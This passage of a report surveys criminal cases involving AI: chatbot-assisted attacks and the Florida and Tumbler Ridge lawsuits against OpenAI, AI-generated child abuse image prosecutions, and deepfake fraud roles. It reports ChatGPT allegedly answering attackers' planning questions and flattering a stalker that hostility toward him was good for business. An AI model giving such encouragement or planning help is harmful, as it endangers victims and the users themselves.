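| Boy of 16, Pirkkala, Finland | 20 May 2025 | Help with a manifesto and with planning | Police investigation after the stabbing | Custody at least |
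| Brett Dadig, Pittsburgh | Indicted December 2025 | Advice about women and about his podcast | The indictment | Charged and in custody at least |
| Woman surnamed Kim, Seoul | Deaths in January and February 2026 | Whether sedatives and alcohol together could kill | Police examined her phone | Charged at least |
| Hisham Abugharbieh, Tampa | April 2026 | Disposal of a body, guns, and his car's identification number | Prosecutors' report, filed within days of his arrest | Charged and in custody; trial set for 3 November 2027 |
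| Juvenile, Tira, Israel | – | – | – | Identified at least |
| Teenager, Sarthe, France | – | An attack he was allegedly preparing | – | Custody at least |
| Man accused of a plot against the Louvre | – | An attack he was allegedly preparing | – | Charged |

### How investigators found the chats

Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police identified him from evidence such as the rental records, and named him publicly before they announced that he had used ChatGPT.

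Prosecutors allege that Ikner, then a 20-year-old student at Florida State University, shot two people dead on campus and wounded five or six others (accounts differ). Police shot and arrested him there. OpenAI told reporters that it learned of the attack in late April 2025, found an account that seemed to be his and gave the information to law enforcement, according to WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026). The company did not answer questions about when it had contacted law enforcement or how its reporting system works.

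The local prosecutor's office later gave a news site more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, roughly 30 a day going back to March 2024. In some, he said he was suicidal or brought up Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. About two hours before the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university.

That last question would have been hard to act on because a classifier would have had to flag it, a reviewer to read it and the police to find him, all within two hours. The older messages left more time, but many people tell a chatbot that they feel suicidal or are curious about a famous terrorist, and very few of them go on to shoot anyone. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether its system had flagged any of these messages before the attack.

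Police in Tampa found the suspect by tracing the victims' movements. Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, both 27-year-old doctoral students at the University of South Florida, disappeared on 16 April 2026. Detectives used phone location data and number-plate readers to follow Limon's phone and his roommate's car to a bridge, where they found Limon's body, according to WLRN's *Court hearing set for man charged with killing two USF students* (2026). They also found Limon's belongings in a rubbish compactor, and blood leading to the bedroom of his roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh. Prosecutors described Abugharbieh's ChatGPT questions in a report they filed to keep him in jail.

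In the Seoul case, two men died in motels after accepting drinks from the same woman, and camera footage connected her to them. Police first arrested her on suspicion of causing a death through injury, a lesser offence than murder. They moved to a murder charge after finding that she had asked ChatGPT about the danger of combining sedatives with alcohol, which suggested that she knew the drinks could be fatal. She denied intending to kill.

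### Why the list has no unidentified attackers

Nearly all the perpetrators in these cases were identified, partly because of how such cases become known. A chat log normally becomes evidence in a murder case only after police have a suspect's phone or know whose account to ask for. If someone consults a chatbot, kills a person and gets away, the case looks like any other unsolved murder. American police solve only about six in ten murders, and some of the killers they don't identify may well have consulted chatbots.

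The pattern is more convincing for public attacks, because a person who opens fire at a university or stabs pupils at a school does so in front of witnesses and usually makes no serious attempt to escape. Police in Pirkkala arrested the boy on the day of the stabbing, which injured three girls, and would have done so whatever software he had used.

The Tampa and Seoul cases are better tests because both suspects allegedly tried to avoid detection. Police still found them through phones, cars and cameras, without a tip from a provider. Asking a chatbot about concealment, as Abugharbieh allegedly did, doesn't guarantee that a suspect will avoid being caught, and it can leave police with a record of the question. Two solved cases can't show how often police find such suspects without a provider's tip.

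Police could look for unidentified attackers who used chatbots by asking a provider for every account used to ask about a particular method shortly before an unsolved killing. Riana Pfefferkorn objects to this kind of broad search. Unless courts allow it, the number of such attackers will probably stay unknown.

Tumbler Ridge is the main exception to the usual order of events. OpenAI's staff had read the attacker's chats and closed her account eight months before the killings, but the police did not have this evidence beforehand. That is why so many of the lawsuits over violence concern this case.

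### Plots that ended before an attack

Singapore's Internal Security Department detained a teenager in August 2024, saying he was preparing an attack in support of Islamic State. He had used a chatbot to draft a pledge of allegiance to the group but never attacked anyone. Singapore's Internal Security Act allows detention without trial, so no court tested the evidence before he was held. This report therefore counts his case as custody, not as a finding of guilt.

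Police also arrested the suspects before any attack in the two French cases, the Sarthe teenager's and the alleged Louvre plot. It is less clear what first led investigators to them. If it was an informant or an intercepted message, the chats only added to the evidence of a plot police already knew about.

In a few other cases, described earlier, the provider did alert the authorities. OpenAI's referrals led to arrests in Brazil and to Darren Zhou's arrest in Florida, and Anthropic's led to the arrest of the Claude user who called herself "Carli". These are the only cases here in which police clearly became involved because of the chats. It is also hardest in these cases to know whether anyone would have been harmed, because the arrests may have prevented the attacks.

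Comparing completed attacks with stopped plots can give the wrong impression of how well detection works. Providers missed some of the completed attacks, and some people whose plots were stopped might never have acted, so the ratio of stopped plots to completed attacks is not a success rate.

Dadig's case fits neither group because the alleged crime was already under way and involved no single planned attack. Federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh accuse him of stalking and threatening more than ten women. An arrest could stop the alleged crime from continuing, but it could not prevent what the women had already been through.

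### How much the chatbots contributed

After the Las Vegas explosion, the sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. Livelsberger may have saved time by asking a chatbot, but he was an experienced soldier who could probably have found the same material with a search engine. On this report's scale, his case counts as advice.

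The Palm Springs bomber allegedly had human help as well. Bartkus died in his attack on a fertility clinic, which injured four other people. Prosecutors accused Park of sending him a large quantity of explosive material, and they disclosed Bartkus's questions to an AI chat program in the court papers against Park. Information about explosives is of little use without the materials, so the alleged supplier's part seems more important than the chatbot's. Park died in a federal jail about three weeks after his arrest, and no jury heard the evidence against him.

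The sharpest disagreement is over ChatGPT's role in the Ikner case. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, said that ChatGPT gave Ikner "significant advice", including on which gun to use and whether it would work at short range, according to CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that could be found in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

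OpenAI's reply answers one part of the accusation well. Ikner almost certainly could have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, because anyone can look up facts about firearms, and a student at the university could have learned when the student union was busiest by walking past it.

That the facts were available elsewhere doesn't settle whether the service behaved acceptably. Someone who asks a librarian about ammunition, a gun-shop clerk about range and a friend about crowds leaves each of them with one harmless-looking question. Ikner put such questions to one service, and also asked it what happens to school shooters and whether three victims would attract media attention. The company had the means to see these questions together, which is a reason to expect more of it than of a search result. The objection, though, is that it failed to notice a danger, which is very different from committing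 murder.

Abugharbieh's questions seem to have had even less effect on the crime. Days before the disappearance, he allegedly asked what would happen to a body left in the rubbish, and ChatGPT replied that the question sounded dangerous. WLRN's *What to know about how the suspect in the killing* (2026) reports that he also asked beforehand whether he could keep a gun at home without a licence. Three days after the students vanished, he asked about surviving a gunshot and whether neighbours would hear his gun. Investigators say he stabbed them, so the gun questions don't match the alleged method, and the last two came too late to be part of the planning.

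The question about disposing of a body, asked days before two people disappeared, matters far more because it is strong evidence of planning if the jury accepts that the suspect typed it. FOX 13's *USF murders suspect being arraigned* reported that Suzy Lopez, the state attorney who will try the case herself, said his questions showed "the premeditated nature of everything that he did". The question does not show that the answer helped him.

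He has pleaded not guilty. A grand jury indicted him on seven charges, according to WUSF's *Roommate accused in killing of two USF doctoral students pleads not guilty* (2026), although FOX 13 reports eight. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

In the Singapore and Pirkkala cases, part of the AI's contribution was writing. A pledge or manifesto can help an attacker explain himself and may inspire others, though it does not injure anyone. The Finnish boy is also said to have used ChatGPT for months while preparing, so "advice" is a fair description of his case as a whole.

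In Dadig's case, prosecutors object to ChatGPT's encouragement rather than to any information it provided. They say he called it his therapist and best friend, and that it told him the hostility his podcast attracted was good for business. If so, OpenAI can't give its usual reply that the material was available from public sources, because the encouragement was directed at him personally. The English judge who sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail accepted that a chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but still sent him to prison. Dadig could make a similar argument, but a court is likely to treat it as an explanation for his conduct and not an excuse, as happened with Chail.

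### A trial delayed by the case against OpenAI

Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors want the death penalty. His trial was originally set for October 2026. In May, his lawyer argued that the amount of evidence, including the chats and the state's investigation of OpenAI, made the proposed deadlines "virtually impossible", according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026). Judge Lance Neff disagreed that the case was complicated and said the law promised a fair trial, not a perfect one. The trial has nevertheless been moved to June 2027.

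WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that in October 2026 the defence asked prosecutors for everything the state had gathered about OpenAI that could bear on guilt or punishment. The request makes sense even if the evidence against Ikner is overwhelming, because the defence in a capital case can present almost anything about the defendant's life that might persuade jurors to spare him. A state official has publicly compared ChatGPT's part to murder, and a defence lawyer could quote that comparison to argue that Ikner was not solely responsible.

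Florida is pursuing two cases that conflict. The more the attorney general blames the chatbot, the more material he gives the defence in the state's prosecution of the gunman. That material need not change the verdict, since an accomplice's guilt doesn't clear the gunman, but it might change the sentence.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026, after his prosecutors read the chat logs. He said that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on handling users' threats, cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes.

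Florida law can treat someone who aids or counsels a crime as if he had committed it himself, but normally only if he intended the crime to happen. ChatGPT cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would need to charge OpenAI or someone who works there. No employee is known to have read Ikner's messages before the attack or to have wanted it to succeed. Prosecutors could instead try a charge based on extreme carelessness. The company's internal policies would then be important evidence, which may be why the subpoenas cover them.

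Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI with any crime. A murder conviction of the company looks very unlikely on the facts public so far. A lesser charge would be more plausible if investigators found that staff had seen the chats and ignored them.

The state also sued OpenAI in civil court on 1 June (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In late September, Uthmeier asked a judge to halt the company's development of new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order would go well beyond compensation for one shooting. He would have to persuade the judge that models that do not exist yet pose an urgent danger, and that a Florida court should stop a California company from building them.

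People affected by the shooting have filed their own lawsuits, including one survivor who sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss three suits over the attack. It argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one of the cases, it also said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

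### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

When an attacker dies, a criminal court can't try anyone unless there was an accomplice. The police may finish their investigation and publish their findings, but without a trial, no defence lawyer or jury will examine them. A civil suit may be the only way for relatives to obtain records of what the attacker told a chatbot, and it also lets them seek compensation from a defendant that can pay.

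OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in a federal court in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge killings. The plaintiffs include relatives, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. They allege that two employees who reviewed the attacker's first account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If they prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the danger became clear only after the killings.

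Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that the families' lawyers also claim OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", and that it told banned users how to return to the service. Neither claim has been through a trial.

British Columbia accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of negligence, of selling a defective product and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, the province wants compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and a court order to prevent a repetition. Niki Sharma, who was the province's attorney general when it sued, separately asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code so that AI companies can be prosecuted for crimes arising from their technology.

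In November OpenAI asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 suits. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots. They also said that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so a therapist's duty to protect under California law does not apply. Finally, they called ChatGPT a changing online service, not a product. If it were a product, OpenAI could be liable for defects even if it had taken reasonable care.

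OpenAI also pointed to the attacker's declining use of ChatGPT, from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. None of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This evidence weakens the claim that ChatGPT helped her plan the school attack, but it is much less relevant to whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025. The company has already conceded that it would refer the same account under its newer criteria, which do not require a user to name a target.

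*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is a further obstacle to the aiding claim. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their services and failing to remove them. The decision interpreted a federal terrorism law, so it does not control a claim under California law, but OpenAI can argue the same reasoning applies. The plaintiffs can answer that a chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a social network mostly distributes what its users write, and that OpenAI's staff had looked at this particular user.

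Negligence looks like the stronger claim because the plaintiffs need to show only that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm, not that it intended or assisted the killings. OpenAI can still contest each of these elements. The plaintiffs must persuade a court to recognise a duty to report, and then show that the Canadian police would probably have prevented the attack if OpenAI had called them.

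The parties also disagree about where to hold the trial. OpenAI says it should be in British Columbia, but the province replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Sharma argued that the decision not to report was made in California. Gulf News notes that a Canadian court would probably award much less money.

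OpenAI wanted to keep the attacker's chats sealed, but Corley ruled on 3 December 2026 that most of them should become public, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. The attacker had told the chatbot that she was a minor with mental health problems, and Corley considered its responses to her a central issue. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that complaints without the remaining redactions were due on the public record on 8 December.

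OpenAI had argued that disclosure could affect the Canadian police investigation. The police took no position before the court, and the province opposed the sealing. OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, the federal privacy law whose application to chatbots is disputed, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT. Corley did not rule that the act excludes chatbots, but other litigants who want a user's conversations are likely to cite the finding.

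### The suits by eight states and Texas

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk.

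Eight states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT wins users' trust by being agreeable, then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan attacks, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The company wants rules that apply to the whole industry.

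The states may have an easier task under consumer law than the Tumbler Ridge families have. A state usually has to prove that a company made misleading claims or used unfair practices, and does not have to show that a particular conversation caused a death. A judge could find that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether the chatbot contributed to any shooting. But such a judgment would do little for the victims of an attack. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states are asking for civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and that some also want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors.

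Texas has filed a similar suit, which also names Altman. The state accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers about the chatbot's safety and mentions its use by people seeking help with violent acts (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

| Proceeding | Latest known state |
|---|---|
| Florida's criminal investigation | Subpoenas issued in April 2026; no charge announced |
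| Florida's civil suit | Filed 1 June 2026; the state asked in September for a temporary halt to new models |
| Private suits over the Florida State University shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of them |
| The 41 Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI has asked for dismissal or a move to British Columbia; hearing on the location set for 17 December 2026 |
| Suits by eight states | Filed 14 October 2026; allegations unproven |
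| Texas's suit | Filed; allegations unproven |

OpenAI has not yet been found liable for a user's violence in any of these proceedings. The company could still settle, as Meta did in August 2026, when it agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to end claims by nearly every state. A settlement would probably bring money and new safeguards sooner than a trial, but it could leave unresolved whether a provider has a legal duty to call the police about a user who frightens its own reviewers.

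## Sexual images made with AI and child abuse material

Convictions are comparatively common for AI misuse involving child sexual abuse material, partly because possessing a sexual image of a child is usually a crime in itself, while asking a chatbot about explosives usually is not. American providers must also report the abuse material they find, and many police forces have specialist units for it. Offenders tend to keep their files, so a search of a phone or laptop often produces the evidence.

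### How police found the offenders

Hugh Nelson, a 27-year-old graphic design student from Bolton, used AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images for people he met in online chatrooms. He made £5,000 in 18 months, according to the BBC's *Man who made 'depraved' child images with AI jailed*. In May 2023 he began talking to an undercover officer in a chatroom he ran, according to Exchange Chambers' *"Landmark" prosecution for David Toal*. Police arrested him the following month and seized his devices. He pleaded guilty to 16 charges, and in October 2024 a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison and a further six on extended licence, a form of supervision after release, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*.

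Nelson's chats mattered more to the investigation than the image files. According to the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, detectives used the chats to identify the photographs he had started from, and could then protect the children in them.

Several American cases began with a report to NCMEC. Meta reported images that an Instagram user had sent to a minor, which led police to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Discord, a chat service, reported David McKeown, a Florida teacher. NCMEC received several reports about Austin Pittman of Ohio for his activity on the messaging app Kik, according to *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio.

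Police learned of all three men through a messaging service. The published accounts mention no report from an AI company. The reporting duty therefore helps explain these cases, but mainly because the men allegedly sent images to other people. A messaging service has nothing to report when someone makes images and shows them to nobody.

In the table, a dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

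| Defendant | Material in the case | How police found him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh Nelson | Images made from photographs of real children | Undercover officer | 18 years |
| Steven Anderegg | Images of invented children | Report about Instagram | Charged; three of four counts remain |
| David McKeown | Child abuse images, with no AI count; animal abuse | Report about Discord | 135 years |
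| Austin Pittman | Real abuse images; AI-altered images of children he had access to | Reports about Kik | 14 years |
| Smith, Florida | 15 counts for abuse images, six for AI images | Report from NCMEC | 10 years |
| Daniel Weatherly | AI images made with a phone app | – | Two years |
| Cody Prater | Real and AI-made images | – | Convicted by a jury |
| Justin Culmo | Five counts for abuse material, one for an altered image of a child | – | 75 years |
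| David Ogden | Filmed abuse of real children; AI images also on his phone | Arrest on the night he abused two children | 170 years |
| James Strahler | Sexual deepfakes of women and boys; threats | Complaints to local police | 15 years |

### How much of the punishment was for AI images

McKeown was sentenced to 135 years in prison in December 2025. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces 135-Year Prison Sentence for Predator*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, lists 25 counts, 19 for possessing child abuse images and six for sexual conduct with an animal. It doesn't describe any of them as concerning AI, though the sentence is easily mistaken for a punishment for AI images.

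When police arrested McKeown, they believed from his messages that he had used AI to make abuse images of real children, some perhaps from his school, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Arrest of Holly Hill Teacher*. By the time he was convicted, police said only that he "appeared" to have done so, according to ClickOrlando's *Former Central Florida teacher gets 135 years in prison* (2025). None of the published charges behind his conviction was for AI images. The same state prosecutors do charge AI images separately when they can. The Florida Attorney General's Office lists six such counts against Smith, alongside 15 for other abuse material. In McKeown's case, prosecutors probably either didn't find AI images on his devices or couldn't prove that he had made any.

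Real abuse also explains the other very long sentences. Ogden entered an apartment where three children were sleeping and filmed himself touching two of them. Police then found earlier recordings on his phone, as well as more than 1,000 AI-made images, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida. A judge would hardly have needed the AI images to reach Ogden's 170-year sentence. In Culmo's case, only one of six counts concerned an altered image, according to the same office's *Oldsmar Man Sentenced To 75 Years*.

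Weatherly's two-year prison sentence is a better guide to the punishment for AI images alone. He pleaded guilty to possessing one obscene image of a minor and had used a phone app to make such images, according to *Texas Man Sentenced To Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida.

Nelson falls somewhere in between. Peters (2024), in *Man sentenced for artificial intelligence enabled indecent image offences*, lists 16 charges against him. Twelve concerned images or an obscene publication. The other four were for encouraging the rape of young children and trying to incite a boy to a sexual act, which are grave crimes even without AI. But the software was central to his business because his customers were paying for the images.

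When a man has real abuse images as well as AI-made ones, prosecutors can convict him more easily because they don't have to prove how he made the AI images. Many convictions in "AI cases" would therefore probably have happened without the AI. A federal jury in Ohio convicted Prater on all four counts, which covered both real and AI-made images, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Repeat sex offender convicted at trial of child pornography crimes*.

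### Keeping an image of a child who does not exist

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Anderegg made thousands of realistic images with Stable Diffusion, a model he could run on his own laptop. The government concedes that the images in the charges show no real child. On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the government cannot prosecute him for merely keeping them at home.

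Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, based that result on three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps obscene material at home, even though a state may ban its sale. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for images of real children, allowing states to ban possession because doing so protects the victims by shrinking the market. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a wider ban that also covered computer-generated images of children who don't exist, since nobody had abused a child to make them.

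Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, real or not. "Obscene" here roughly means patently offensive sexual material without serious value. Anderegg's images allegedly met that test, but *Stanley* applied because he kept them at home, and the exception in *Osborne* did not apply because they showed no real child.

The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, and that a ban would reduce the market for real abuse material. It also argued that police can no longer tell AI images from photographs, and so may waste time searching for children who don't exist. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left open whether evidence of a much more direct link between invented images and abuse could justify a ban, but Lee found that the government had only repeated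 its earlier arguments.

The fourth argument has become much stronger since 2002, when computer images seldom fooled anyone. Lee and one colleague wrote separately that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court. Clubic's *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles* notes that the government could ask for it in this case. No such request appears to be public.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. If the production charge holds up, someone who generates such images at home can still go to prison for making them, even though the ruling allows him to keep them. The ruling also doesn't cover altered pictures of identifiable children, like Pittman's, because the Supreme Court left those out of its 2002 decision.

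Weatherly's conviction, in another part of the country, was also for possessing an obscene image. A defendant there, or one charged under Florida's own law on AI images, could try Anderegg's argument, but those courts don't have to follow the ruling. The defence would not be available in France, where, Clubic reports, the penal code punishes possession even if the image shows no real person.

British law also punishes possession of non-photographic images, but treats realistic ones more severely. Prosecutors can treat an AI picture as a "pseudo-photograph" if it could pass for a photograph. According to the College of Policing, Nelson's images looked like cartoons and did not meet that test. Yet Peters records that Nelson admitted four counts of distributing pseudo-photographs. The images' link to the original photographs may explain this, since British law also covers images derived from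 a photograph.

### Operation Cumberland

In November 2024 Danish police arrested a man for running an online platform that sold AI-made abuse images. On 26 February 2025 police in several countries arrested suspected members of the same group in Operation Cumberland. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* reported that police had identified 273 suspects, searched 33 houses and seized 173 devices. Police had arrested fewer than one in ten of the suspects. Europol, the EU's police agency, expected more arrests.

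According to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*, Europol said the lack of national laws against such images had made the investigation "exceptionally challenging". This is fairly good evidence that possession laws matter. The police had the names of people who apparently used the platform, but in some countries there may have been no offence to charge them with.

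The outcome of the Danish suspect's case does not appear to be public, nor does the number of convictions that followed the 25 arrests. The Council of Europe describes searches linked to a suspect in Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, who had used the platform. Police there planned to send the case to prosecutors in Banja Luka. The platform took subscriptions through PayPal, so its customers left payment records that a man working alone on his laptop would not.

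### Deepfakes of adults and classmates

Prosecutors can rely on possession charges less often when the victim is an adult, because keeping a fake nude picture of an adult is legal in most places. Publishing one without consent became a federal crime in the United States in May 2025, under the Take It Down Act.

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was probably the first person convicted under it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent one woman's colleagues a fake video of her having sex with her father. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos and posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child abuse.

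404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 and was later sentenced to 15 years. The Take It Down Act probably accounts for little of that sentence. It took effect only a few weeks before his arrest, and its maximum penalty is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. He was also charged with cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, and prosecutors could have brought both charges without the new law.

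Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, so a ban from one provider would hardly have slowed him down. He was easy to identify because he phoned his victims and left voicemails. Experts warned in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute. A case in which a stranger posted one fake picture from a throwaway account would be a better test of that warning, because the perpetrator would be harder to identify.

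South Korean police caught 682 people for sexual deepfakes in 2024, and 548 of them, or 80 per cent, were teenagers or younger. About 100 were under 14, too young to face criminal punishment. That September, parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, including those of adults. This lets police bring the kind of charge that works well against child abuse material.

When suspects are minors, their school may punish them and the case may never reach court. Beverly Hills, for example, expelled five pupils in 2024 for making fake nudes of classmates. Juvenile courts also often seal their records, so conviction counts will miss many offenders who are known at their schools. For a 13-year-old, discipline and a frank talk with the parents may well be the better response, though the girls in the pictures may disagree.

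### The people the law rarely reaches

Police had no reason to look at Anderegg's laptop until someone sent images to a minor over Instagram. A person who runs an open-weight model at home and keeps the results private may never come to their attention. Nobody knows how many people do this, and the high conviction rate among known cases doesn't include them.

The operators of "nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are also hard to reach because many hide behind shell companies or work from abroad. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in 2024, but the civil case could only close the sites or impose financial penalties on their owners, not send anyone to prison. An operator whose site is closed can reopen it under a new name.

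### Whether a developer can commit the crime

To convict a developer under American criminal law, prosecutors normally have to prove that it knew about the illegal images or intended to help someone make them. Knowing that some unidentified users will misuse a general-purpose tool is unlikely to be enough. Section 230, the law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post, does not block federal criminal charges, so the main obstacle is proving knowledge or intent.

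Nelson used software from the company Daz 3D, whose licence forbids using it to make child abuse images. The company condemned the misuse and said its policy was to help the police as needed, according to ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI*. The licence would make it harder to argue that Daz 3D wanted customers like Nelson, while a business that advertises an app for undressing schoolgirls would have no such defence.

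It is harder to hold a company to account for leaving a feature running after it learns that its own model is producing abuse images. French prosecutors are investigating X, which offers the Grok chatbot, for suspected offences that include complicity in spreading such images. They searched its Paris offices in February 2026. No developer of a general-purpose model is known to have been convicted of such a crime.

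The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing, making or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to find an image or connect the toolmaker to a particular customer. The offence would cover someone who adapts an open-weight model for this purpose and passes it on, but not the developer of the original model, who designed it for something else.

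Strict possession laws also create a legal risk for developers, because a company that tests whether its model can produce abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces one. Britain proposed an exemption for authorised testers in November 2025, which seems sensible because offenders may otherwise be the first to discover that a model can produce these images.

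## Fraud with cloned voices, fake faces and written scripts

Keeping a fake video of a company's finance director is not normally a crime, so fraud investigators can't rely on the possession charges that help convict people who keep child abuse images. They have to show that someone used the video to deceive a victim and connect a particular person to the deception. The money is often their best lead, but the people who receive it may never have seen the video.

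### The roles in a fraud

A large fraud usually involves several kinds of work, though one person may do more than one of them.

| Role | Work | What can lead police to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Script writer | Invents the false identity and writes the messages, often with a chatbot | The AI provider's account and chat records |
| Impersonator | Talks to the victim behind a false name, face or voice | The premises, phones and computers the gang uses |
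| Account supplier | Provides bank accounts, phone lines or online accounts | Registration documents and rental contracts |
| Money carrier | Passes money through a bank account or collects cash | Bank records, cameras, and victims who have met the carrier |
| Organiser | Recruits and pays the others | Colleagues who talk, and the final destination of the money |

Chatbots and face-swapping software mostly help with writing and impersonation. Gangs still need people to supply accounts and move money, and these people are often the ones who go to prison. Three Hong Kong cases show why, although press reports on them don't mention AI.

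A 34-year-old man was jailed for four years for letting about HK$11.6 million from an investment fraud pass through his bank account, according to The Standard's *Dummy account holder gets enhanced four-year jail term over $11.6m money laundering*. Eight months of the sentence were added at prosecutors' request to deter others. Since October 2023, Hong Kong courts have lengthened the sentences of 516 people for renting, lending or selling their accounts.

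A university student earned HK$8,000 for posing as a Chinese security official and collecting cash from fraud victims. One victim thought he looked too young for the job and photographed him. Another went to the police, who arranged a meeting and arrested the student there (黃, 2026, *為8千元報酬扮輔警收電騙款項 大學生認4罪囚40月*). He was sentenced to 40 months in prison. The charges describe his co-conspirators only as persons unknown.

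In the third case, six Malaysians ran equipment that let callers abroad phone victims through Hong Kong SIM cards. The callers made 85,000 calls in ten days and took HK$5.87 million from 43 people, according to HK01's *6馬來西亞人來港電騙判囚 管理「貓池」10日騙587萬 囚40至53月*. The judge accepted there was no evidence the six had made calls or collected money, but found they must have known about the fraud and jailed them for 40 to 53 months.

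All these men did work that the frauds depended on, so the sentences seem fair. But a gang can easily replace a student who works for HK$8,000, so jailing him doesn't stop the callers from trying again.

The frauds in the next table did allegedly involve AI. Only Smith's case is known to have ended in a sentence. A dash means no figure is available.

| Case | Reported loss or proceeds | AI material | Latest known outcome |
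|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong | HK$200 million | Fake video of executives | No known arrest |
| Loan fraud, Hong Kong | HK$200,000 | Swapped faces in online applications | Nine arrested |
| Hung Hom romance ring, Hong Kong | HK$360 million | Swapped faces in video calls | 27 arrested |
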